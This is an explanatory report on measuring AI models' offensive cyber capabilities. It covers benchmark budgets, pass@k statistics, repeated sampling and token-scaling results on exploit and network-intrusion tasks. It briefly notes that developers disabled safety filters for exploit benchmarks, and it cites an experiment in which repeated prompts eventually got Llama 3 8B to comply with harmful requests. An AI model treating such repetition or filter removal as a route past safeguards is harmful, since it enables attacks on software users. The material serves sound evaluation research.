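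GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.1 refused 23. Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every vulnerability, and they acknowledge that some may not be exploitable. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or 17.5 percent of the benchmark, but its success rate on the solvable tasks is unknown and may be higher.

A fixed-budget benchmark score counts all failures alike, although they have different causes. If the budget ran out, a well-resourced user can pay for a larger budget. A better scaffold may help if the model stopped early. If the flaw is not exploitable, more spending will not produce an exploit.

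### What the benchmark supplies

While caps lower scores, benchmarks also raise them by doing work for the agent that a field campaign has to do itself.

The description of the flaw is one such aid, and CyberGym gives some idea of how much it helps by testing agents at four levels of information. At level 0, the agent gets only the code. Level 1, the main test, adds a description of the flaw, with a median length of 24 words. Level 2 adds a record of where the program crashed, and level 3 adds the patch. With the OpenHands scaffold, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 percent of the flaws at level 0 and about 9.4 percent, almost three times as many, at level 1.

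*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) calls level 1 the most realistic of the four levels because it resembles the work of a developer who has received a bug report. That is reasonable for reproducing flaws, but level 0 is closer to the real task of discovering them. However, level 0's answer key covers only the intended flaw, and the same limitation would have hidden o3's logoff bug.

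CyberGym-E2E gives credit for flaws other than the intended one, which greatly raises its scores. GPT-5.4 scored 65.9 percent when any flaw it found and fixed was counted. In 22.2 percent of the tasks, its patch also stopped the original triggering input, which is how Shi and colleagues identify the intended flaw. Neither figure measures how often the model would find a flaw in current software, because the benchmark uses old code known to contain at least one flaw, and its builders kept only cases with a working build and an input that reliably caused a crash.

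In the field, the code may contain nothing that the agent can find. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 on current versions of 431 open-source projects, with no description and no guarantee of a flaw. Across the projects' 1,748 testable programs, the search produced 56 crashes, which manual checking narrowed to 22 new vulnerabilities, or about 1.3 per hundred programs. On a sample of CyberGym tasks, each with a known flaw and a description, GPT-5 with the same scaffold succeeded 22 percent of the time. The two rates measure different tasks, and nobody knows how many of the 1,748 programs contained a flaw that GPT-5 could have found. Even so, the benchmark score is not the chance of finding a vulnerability in a new program.

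Benchmarks also prepare the program so that it builds and runs, and many let the agent check its own attempts. SWE-Test measures how much such checking can help by setting the same 60 tasks with and without feedback on how close an input came to the target branch. Seven models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved an average of 19.3 percent of the tasks without feedback and 36.4 percent with it. A crash detector in a field campaign usually gives less guidance, since it reports nothing until the program goes wrong, so the gain may be smaller.

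A benchmark score can also depend on special access to the model. For ExploitGym, Anthropic and OpenAI switched off the safety filters that normally block exploit development. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit, and the filters blocked 88 percent of runs before the agent used any tools. A user without special access would have scored much lower than the published result, however much they spent.

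Models may also remember published patches or bug reports, which would raise scores further. However, neither CyberGym (Wang et al.) nor CyberGym-E2E (Shi et al.) found a significant difference in scores between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff.

Because of these aids, a benchmark score may not be a lower bound on performance in the field. Even a large elicitation gap on CyberGym would not show how many unknown flaws the same model could find for the same money.

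### What developers and evaluators disclose

*CT0* (2026), a paper on a security model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget "measures the budget as much as the model". Under the paper's own protocol, which sets a tight budget, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 50 of 171 subtasks (29.2 percent), and another model left 117 unanswered after five steps. A reader who doesn't know the protocol could easily mistake these results for the limits of what the models can do.

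The protocol should also specify the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. On a sample of CyberGym tasks, GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM report CyberGym results in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its tests. A difference of a few points between the scores in two system cards means little unless the reasoning settings, scaffolds and numbers of runs are comparable.

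The number of runs can vary even within one developer's report. Cheng and colleagues give Anthropic's results from one run per task on ExploitGym, three runs per prompt variant on ExploitBench, and the best of eight runs on a test of software that manages cryptocurrency. Their ExploitBench figure also depends on which runs they combine. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws with the ordinary prompt and on 16 with a variant that encouraged it to continue. Combining both variants, for six runs per flaw, raises the total to 21. Cheng and colleagues explain how they reached 21, but citing that number alone would make the model look better than the 18 it achieved with the ordinary prompt.

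AISI provides more detail for its simulated attack on a company network. It plots progress against tokens spent, shows the range between the best and worst runs, and gives the number of runs behind each curve, including where that number falls. Three models, including Mythos Preview, had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Three older models had fifteen runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million, so the right-hand end of their curves is less certain.

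The most useful addition to a single score would be the share of failed runs that reached the time limit. Wang and colleagues report something close to this, the timeout rates for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If few failed runs reach the limit, allowing more time is unlikely to change the score much unless the scaffold also gets the agent to use it. If half do, the evaluator cannot tell from the score what the model would have achieved with more time.

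## Repeated sampling and the chance that one run in many succeeds

A model's output is partly random, so a second run may succeed where the first failed. The gain from many runs depends on the per-run success rate, p.

### The formula for pass@k

A run that finds a bug with probability p misses it with probability 1 − p. If k runs are independent, the chance that they all miss is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one run succeeds, so the probability of at least one success, called pass@k, is:

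pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run has a success rate p of 8 percent, roughly o3's rate on the Kerberos bug, the chance of at least one success is 57 percent in 10 runs and 90 percent in 28. At p = 1 percent, the chance is less than 10 percent in 10 runs and 63 percent in 100, and reaching 90 percent takes 230 runs. When p is small, a 90 percent chance takes about 2.3/p runs, so halving the success rate doubles the number of runs needed.

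Small errors in p can considerably change the number of runs needed. The 95 percent interval for o3's rate ran from 3.5 to 15 percent, so a 90 percent chance of at least one success could take about 15 to 65 runs. The formula also counts a success even if nobody could tell it from the false reports.

Suppose an experimenter has made n runs on a task and c of them succeeded. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average for k above 1, because the curve flattens as p rises. Guessing p too high therefore adds less to the answer than guessing it too low by the same amount takes away. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, used an unbiased estimator that Chen and colleagues had introduced in 2021:

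estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains, the estimate is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the record include at least one success. With n = 100 runs, c = 8 successes and k = 10, the estimate is 58 percent.

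The estimator works only when k is no larger than n, and it becomes noisier for a single task as k approaches n. If an evaluator makes three runs and computes pass@3, the estimate is 100 percent with at least one success and zero with none, whatever the true rate. Averaging over many tasks reduces this noise, so a best-of-three score can be informative for a whole benchmark even though the estimate for any one flaw in it is unreliable.

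### Why a benchmark average cannot go into the formula

Using a published one-run score as p overestimates what a hundred runs would achieve, often by a wide margin.

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 100 bugs. In each run, a model has a 50 percent chance of finding each of 10 bugs, a 5 percent chance for each of another 30, and a 0.1 percent chance for each of the remaining 60. Its expected score on one run is 6.56 percent.

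| Runs per bug | True expected share of bugs found | Result of putting the average into the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 22.6% | 49.3% |
| 100 | 45.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 77.9% | 100% |

After 100 runs, the model has found almost all of the first 40 bugs and about 6 of the other 60. The easy bugs account for most of the average, but further runs on them add nothing once they have been found. Finding 90 of the 100 bugs would take about 1,800 runs per bug, whereas applying the formula to the average gives 34.

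The error always goes in this direction. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) attributes it to Jensen's inequality, a general result about averaging curved functions. The two columns agree only when every task has the same success rate.

In Brown and colleagues' data, Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming-contest problems with one sample each. With 10,000 samples each, it solved 7.1 percent, more than 300 times as many. If every problem had had the same 0.02 percent success rate per sample, the formula would have given 86 percent.

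### How hard tasks slow the gains

Brown and colleagues sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem on mathematics and programming tasks. They also made up to 250 attempts per task on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues for a model to fix. The open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of these issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best published one-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43 percent.

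In many of these tests, coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solves) kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude, but each tenfold increase raised it only modestly. The curves often fit a power law, in which the logarithm of coverage is proportional to the number of samples raised to a fixed power. The fit was loose in some tests, especially on one set of formal mathematics proofs.

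If each run on a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k runs fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) confirmed this in the data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They asked why the average failure rate over many problems falls only as a power law, which is much slower, when the rate on each problem falls exponentially.

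After k runs, a model has probably solved the problems whose success rate per run, p, is well above 1/k, and probably hasn't solved those whose p is well below it. The number of unsolved problems therefore depends on how many have a p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below x is proportional to x^b for small x, the unsolved share after k runs falls roughly as k^(−b).

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a precise version. If the density of success rates near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), then for large k:

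−log(pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Γ is the gamma function, whose value here is fixed for any given b. The left side is almost equal to the unsolved share when that share is small. They also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a tail of this shape. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same relation.

The exponent b determines how much extra runs help. Ten times as many runs reduce the remaining failures to a tenth if b is 1, but only halve them if b is 0.3. At the lower value, a user can keep finding new things for a very long time, but the number of runs needed for each new find rises steeply.

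Some models have no such tail. In one experiment on getting models to comply with harmful requests, every prompt eventually worked on Llama 3 8B, and the failure rate fell faster than a power law. At the other extreme, Brown and colleagues found that the eight Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 samples.

None of this evidence comes from vulnerability discovery. Success rates seem likely to vary widely there too, since some bugs are obvious and others depend on rare interactions, but neither study gives an exponent for vulnerability discovery.

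### Forecasting a thousand runs from ten

Large campaigns are expensive, so evaluators would like to forecast the result of many runs on each task from a few. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that the obvious method, plotting pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales and extending the line, works poorly. Some of the extended lines predicted success rates above 100 percent. The points on the line all come from the same runs, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law that this method relies on may also appear only at values of k beyond the evaluator's data.

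They instead estimate the spread of success rates first. They assume it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve that best explains the number of successes on each problem. They also give more of the runs to the hardest problems, since those determine pass@k at large k. On coding, mathematics and harmful-request data with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, this method gave the most accurate forecasts up to k = 1,000. They could not test it on success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

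Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of beta curves and also calculate confidence intervals. They used five trials per task to estimate two measures for 60 trials, one of which averages pass@k over every k up to 60. On competition mathematics, their method had an average error of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 14.8 for putting each task's observed success rate into the formula. With only 30 tasks, however, the 95 percent confidence intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the unbiased estimator when there are at least k trials.

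Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, examined how far any such method can go by calculating the full range of answers that fit a set of results when no particular curve is assumed. They used Brown and colleagues' 10,000 samples per problem as the reference. On that reference data, Llama-3-70B would leave about 3.1 percent of 128 mathematics problems unsolved after 1,000 runs. The results of only 16 runs per problem are compatible with anything from 0.003 to 7.6 percent.

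This range does not include ordinary sampling noise, because Singh and Singh assumed an unlimited supply of similar problems. Testing more problems would not narrow the range, but running each problem more times would. With 64 runs per problem, it shrinks to between 3.08 and 3.19 percent. More runs help because 16 runs can hardly distinguish a success rate of 0.1 percent from zero, a difference that is decisive over 1,000 runs.

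Choosing a curve removes the ambiguity but can introduce a large error. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, a beta curve fitted to 64 runs per problem predicted that 0.001 percent would remain unsolved after 1,000 runs, but the estimate from the recorded samples is about 0.2 percent. One hard problem among many easy ones caused nearly all of the failures, and the smooth curve did not account for it.

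A security benchmark with three runs per task provides a much weaker basis for forecasting. A bug with a 0.1 percent success rate per run has a 99.7 percent chance of producing three failures, which would make it look the same as a bug the model can never find. A forecast for a thousand-run campaign would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve. It would also assume that the campaign's code resembles the benchmark's. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which extrapolates from small tests to the scale of public deployment, relies on a similar assumption about future queries.

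### When runs repeat one another

Fresh runs with the same model, prompt and code are independent in the sense the formula requires, but the success rate p is specific to that set-up. If the prompt leads the model to misread a function, the model will probably misread it again in the next run.

Suppose half of all sensible prompts give a 20 percent chance of finding a certain bug on each run, the other half give no chance, and the user cannot tell them apart. If the user picks one prompt at random and runs it 20 times, the chance of finding the bug at least once is 49 percent. If the user picks a new prompt at random for every run, it is 88 percent. Both approaches use 20 runs and have an average success rate of 10 percent per run.

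Runs that read notes from earlier runs are not independent either. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such methods from their analysis because the success rate changes as the model learns from its failures. Repetition could therefore help more than the formula would predict, or less if an early mistake misleads all later attempts.

Shared equipment can also make runs fail together. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same deliberately insecure system. An outage at Anthropic cut short 39 of the Claude Sonnet 4 runs, which Erdem had mistakenly counted as refusals in an earlier draft. Claude succeeded fully in 61 runs, so every uninterrupted run may have succeeded. The 61 percent rate is therefore a poor estimate of Claude's success rate when there is no outage.

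*The History Is the Detector* (2026), a study of a model-based scanner, describes ten identical scans of Pillow, a Python image library. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. Together, the scans identified 243 distinct locations, 56 of which appeared in all ten scans. On average, the second scan added 32 new locations and the third added 18, bringing coverage to 76 percent of the total.

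If all 243 locations had been equally likely to appear, three scans would have covered about 91 percent of them, and fewer than one location would have appeared in all ten. The scanner evidently reported some locations nearly every time and others rarely. These are reports rather than confirmed vulnerabilities, and according to the study, more reports may not contain proportionally more real flaws.

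*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), by the security company Snyk, suggests that reports of real flaws may recur more often than other reports. Of the 158 known findings that appeared in at least one of five identical runs, 134 appeared in all five. Only 22 of the 161 other reports appeared in every run, and half of the 161 appeared just once. But Snyk's own scanner supplied the list of known findings, so the list may favor flaws that are easy to recognize, and some of the other reports may be correct. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found less stability. None of the models it tested gave the same results across three repetitions, and only Gemini came close.

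Changing the model can uncover flaws that repeated runs of the same model miss. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) describes two scans with each of 24 configurations. On average, one scan found 68 to 91 percent of the flaws that the same model found in two. In its two scans, the best configuration found only 160 of the 265 confirmed security flaws that all 24 found together. Part of that gap arises because the group ran 24 times as many scans, but 38 of the flaws were found by only one model.

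Runs directed at different files search for different bugs. If 100 files each contain one bug, and a run has a 5 percent chance of finding the bug in its file, a thousand runs on a single file would almost certainly find that one bug. Ten runs on each file would find about 40. Anthropic's OpenBSD search spread its thousand runs across files, so the success rate for runs aimed at the file containing the 27-year-old bug could be much higher than the 0.1 percent suggested by one success in a thousand runs.

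### One success, consistent success and recall

Pass@k is the right measure for someone who needs one success and can tolerate failed runs, but a team that scans every change to its software needs the scanner to work each time. Researchers measure this reliability with pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, which is p^k for a single task. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) gives its unbiased estimator as C(c, k)/C(n, k) and credits the measure to an earlier benchmark, τ-bench.

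The table applies both estimators to Erdem's counts, with k = 3. Success means fully exploiting the target, so these figures concern attacks on known weak points rather than discovery.

| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | At least one success in three | Three successes in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 99.7% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 94% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 92% | 17% |
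| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 58% | 1.4% |

The top three models look nearly alike when judged by whether they succeed at least once, but Gemini is far more consistent. Even the weakest model has a 95 percent chance of at least one success in ten runs, so pass@10 would hardly distinguish between the four.

A high pass@k can coexist with low recall, which is the share of all existing bugs that the runs find together. Suppose a program contains one bug that each run finds half the time and nine that each run finds 1 percent of the time. Ten runs will almost certainly find at least one bug, but on average they will find only about 19 percent of them. An attacker may need only the easy bug, but a defender who stops after ten runs would leave about eight bugs in the program.

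### CyberGym with one run and with thirty

Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives the clearest published comparison on a security benchmark, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym. The model reproduced 28.9 percent of the known vulnerabilities with one trial per task and the public leaderboard's $2 limit, and 66.7 percent with 30 trials per task and no such limit.

The same post reports that the model came across previously unknown vulnerabilities in the benchmark's programs in 5 percent of cases with one trial and in over 33 percent of projects with 30. Finding unknown vulnerabilities is closer to discovery than reproducing a flaw from a description is. Repetition raised the rate of such finds almost sevenfold, compared with a little over twofold for reproduction.

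Anthropic changed both the number of trials and the spending limit between the tests, so the gains do not isolate the effect of repetition. The costs suggest that repetition accounted for most of the improvement. Thirty trials on one task cost about $45, an average of $1.50 each, which is below the original $2 limit. Some expensive trials may still have succeeded only because the limit was removed.

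Both results are well below what the formula predicts from the averages. A uniform success rate of 28.9 percent would give practically 100 percent after 30 trials, and a uniform 5 percent would give 79 percent. The model failed all 30 trials on a third of the known vulnerabilities, so its success rate on many of those was probably a few percent or less.

The later successes also cost more. With one trial per task, at no more than $2 and a 28.9 percent success rate, each reproduced vulnerability costs no more than $7. With 30 trials, the average rises to about $67, and each additional vulnerability reproduced costs roughly $115. Stopping work on a task after the first success would cost less, since the $45 per task covers all 30 trials.

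Anthropic compares models on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles, at 1, 10 and 30 trials. Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 percent of 37 puzzles within ten trials, while Sonnet 3.7, released about seven months earlier, solved 35.9 percent. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one trial than Claude Opus 4.1, released only two months earlier, did with ten.

Anthropic's 2026 results do not allow an equivalent comparison, because Cheng and colleagues do not give one-trial scores. They report the best of eight trials on 12 recent flaws in cryptocurrency software, and by that measure Mythos Preview exploited all 12.

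Evaluators also have to choose between more runs per task and more tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* ran three trials per configuration, but the expense limited it to ten CyberGym tasks. CyberGym's creators chose those ten to balance bugs that leading models usually reproduce with bugs they rarely reproduce. This mix is useful for studying how models differ, but an average over it would be an especially poor input to the formula.

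### Many runs of a small model

Many runs of a cheap model might solve more problems than a few runs of an expensive one. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6 percent of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 percent for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24.0 percent for $39. When they compared two sizes of Llama 3 using equal amounts of compute, the smaller one did better on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger one usually did better on programming contests.

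Hacktron, a company that sells automated code scanning, argues that repeated runs of a small model can be more likely to find a security flaw than one run of a large model at the same total cost. If the large model finds a flaw 90 percent of the time and the small one finds it 50 percent of the time at a tenth of the price, ten runs of the small model have a 99.9 percent chance of finding it at least once. The advantage can reverse on a harder flaw. If the large model's rate falls to 50 percent and the small model's to 5 percent, the ten small runs have only a 40 percent chance.

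Hacktron tested this on two login-bypass flaws in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls access to websites. Its researcher had already found both with Claude and some manual guidance. Hacktron prepared the code once, then repeated the analysis with each model. The last two columns of the table show how many scans would give at least a 90 percent chance of finding each flaw, calculated from the observed success rates.

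| Model | Found flaw A | Found flaw B | Cost per scan | Reports per scan | Scans for 90% on each flaw | Cost of those scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | $79 | 260 | 2 | $158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | $122 | 1,120 | 6 | $732 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | $55 | 390 | 2 | $110 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | $12 | 30 | 5 | $60 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | $10 | 490 | 3 | $30 |
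| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $2.80 | 78 | 22 | $62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | $7.30 | 180 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $3.70 | 264 | 1 | $4 |

These figures support the case for some small models. GPT-5.4 mini would reach 90 percent for a fifth of the cost of Opus 4.6, and Flash Lite would do so for much less. But GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest per scan, would cost about as much as the full-sized GPT-5.4. Hacktron suggests that Flash Lite did well either because it may be very good or because the company may have unintentionally tuned its prompts to the model, since the company uses small models during development.

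The last two columns are rough estimates because they are based on so few scans. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from 0.3 to 45 percent. For GPT-5.4 nano, the number of scans needed could therefore be between 4 and about 900, at a cost of $11 to $2,500. Haiku may still be able to find flaw A, but its ten failures give no basis for estimating how many scans would be enough.

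The costs also exclude checking the reports. Twenty-two scans with GPT-5.4 nano would produce about 1,700 reports, including duplicates, compared with about 520 from two Opus scans and 150 from five GPT-5.4 scans. The security company Semgrep makes the same point in *Needles and haystacks*. It accepts that running an open model ten times makes financial sense if each run is a tenth of the price, but it puts an acceptable false-positive rate first. At those numbers the querying costs are equal, so any extra checking would make the open model more expensive.

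Other evidence for small models comes from tests that gave them substantial help. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an article for the security company AISLE, that small open models recovered much of the analysis behind the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that the models received the relevant code, a description of the flaw and hints. AISLE later released a scanner meant to search whole codebases without being told where to look. The company says in *System Over Model* that the scanner repeatedly detected one of the showcased flaws, in the FreeBSD operating system, using models with as few as 3.6 billion active parameters.

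Results for the OpenBSD flaw were less uniform. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the security company Vidoc found that Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in three out of three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. If GPT-5.4 also had three runs, the gap could be due to chance, because three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 71 percent. Only more runs could show whether GPT-5.4 needs about ten attempts to find the flaw or would still fail after a thousand.

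## How much compute a single run may use

Extra runs help only if each one has some chance of success. If a model needs 30 million tokens to reach a flaw and the evaluator stops every run at 10 million, a thousand runs will not find it. A larger budget per run could allow the model to reach it.

A user can therefore spend the same money on depth, by letting one run continue for longer, or on breadth, by starting more runs from scratch. A longer run lets the agent build on what it has learned and recover from mistakes. Pass@k measures the value of additional runs. Anthropic's thousand-run search of OpenBSD used a good deal of both depth and breadth.

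### The capability curve

A capability curve shows the success rate at every run budget up to some maximum. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, calculate it from the records of long runs. Let s_i be the final score of run i, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let κ_i be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. Then:

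S_i(t) = s_i · 1(κ_i ≤ t)

The term 1(κ_i ≤ t) equals 1 if the run reached its score within t tokens and 0 if it did not. The capability curve is the average over all N runs:

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N

Suppose an evaluator makes four runs with a cap of 50 million tokens each. One succeeds after 3 million tokens, another after 20 million, and two fail. The curve of success rate against token budget is at zero below 3 million tokens, rises to 25 percent there, and reaches 50 percent at 20 million. A fixed-budget benchmark with a cap of 2.5 million tokens would have measured a success rate of zero.

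The curve can never fall, because a success still counts whatever the agent does afterwards. This is reasonable when software such as a crash detector records the success as it happens, but it can overstate performance when a model might replace a right answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of their benchmarks.

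If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve with more tokens. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result, g, is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counts as nearly flat if g is below 1.

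### How a run outlasts its context window

The smallest context window in their tests held 200,000 tokens, yet they allowed runs of up to 100 million tokens. Much of the difference arises because the model rereads its whole context at every turn, and evaluators count that input each time. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the context holds 100,000 after 50 turns, but the model has read about 2.5 million. A run capped at 2.5 million tokens could therefore end before the window was full.

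Longer runs need context compaction, in which the model summarizes its earlier turns and the scaffold replaces them with the summary. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, this happened whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. If the context averaged 100,000 tokens, a budget of 50 million tokens would allow about 500 turns.

Compaction loses detail, and a summary that left out one of the two lines of code behind a use-after-free could hide the flaw. McFadyen and colleagues used only one compaction method, so their results do not show how much a better one would help.

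### Larger budgets on AISI's security tasks

For older models, extra tokens often raised the cost but did little to improve results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with Irregular, reports that this changed with models released from November 2025 onward.

AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on some of their private security tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

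Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore gained about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, but used ten times as many extra tokens. AISI cautions that it did too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely. It also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

These runs were inexpensive. At the 50-million-token cap, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easy tasks to about $20 on most hard ones, though a few hard tasks cost nearly $100 a run. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, compared with roughly $31,000 for one pass through ExploitGym with GPT-5.5.

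AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from the summer of 2026, reports the effect as a change in what AISI calls the 80 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest tasks in AISI's suite take an estimated 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve slightly beyond them.

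The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released in the year before the follow-up, the fitted trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If steepness means doublings per month, each doubling took about 38 percent less time at the higher cap.

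A fixed cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each of 78 security tasks and 211 software tasks. The software tasks came from METR, a research organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. In both sets, this minimum rose as a power of the time a person would need, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens.

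AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These are only a loose guide, and they rise faster than the exponents imply. According to the exponents, a task sixty times as long should need at most sixty times as many tokens.

Judging by the exponents, many long tasks probably also fail for reasons other than the token cap. If the cap were the only obstacle, raising it twentyfold should have lengthened the horizon at least twentyfold, but the horizon grew about sevenfold.

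### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into step by step. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. According to AISI, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In AISI's first tests of its ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59 percent.

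The table gives later results on "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 22 | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 in later results |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Not given | 6 of 10 |
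| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models in July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The last three rows come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). With ten runs per model, even the rise from three to six completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be chance. AISI also saw the newer version complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs. No model had done so before, which makes this stronger evidence of improvement.

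The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that even the best models had not yet plateaued. McFadyen and colleagues later examined five models, including the newer Mythos Preview, and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The curves for the other two, Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had flattened, probably because Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack and Sonnet 4.5 was stuck early on.

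The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing the range by July 2026. Their scores have little room to rise, so this range can no longer measure how much they would gain from a larger compute budget.

The price of a long run varies widely between models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts a run of 100 million tokens at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the models did not make equal progress with the same number of tokens, and DeepSeek's model got less far than Sonnet 4.5.

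The same study matched open-weight models with older closed models on AISI's shorter tasks, using a low cap of 2.5 million tokens and five attempts per task. When AISI repeated the comparison at 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. A low cap can therefore rank some models reasonably well even if it understates what all of them can do.

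### Results on seven benchmarks

McFadyen and colleagues tested whether longer runs help outside security by running six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five other benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. They gave each model five runs per task in which the software reported whether an answer was correct, and five in which it only confirmed receiving one. They also analyzed existing results from "The Last Ones" and from 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a program or system to obtain a secret string.

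The gain in the table is the average increase in score when the budget rises from the top of the usual published range to this study's cap.

| Benchmark | Usual published budget, in tokens | Cap in this study | Average gain, in percentage points | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Not compared | 50 million | Not calculated | All ten |
| The Last Ones | Not compared | 100 million | Not calculated | Three of five |
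| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
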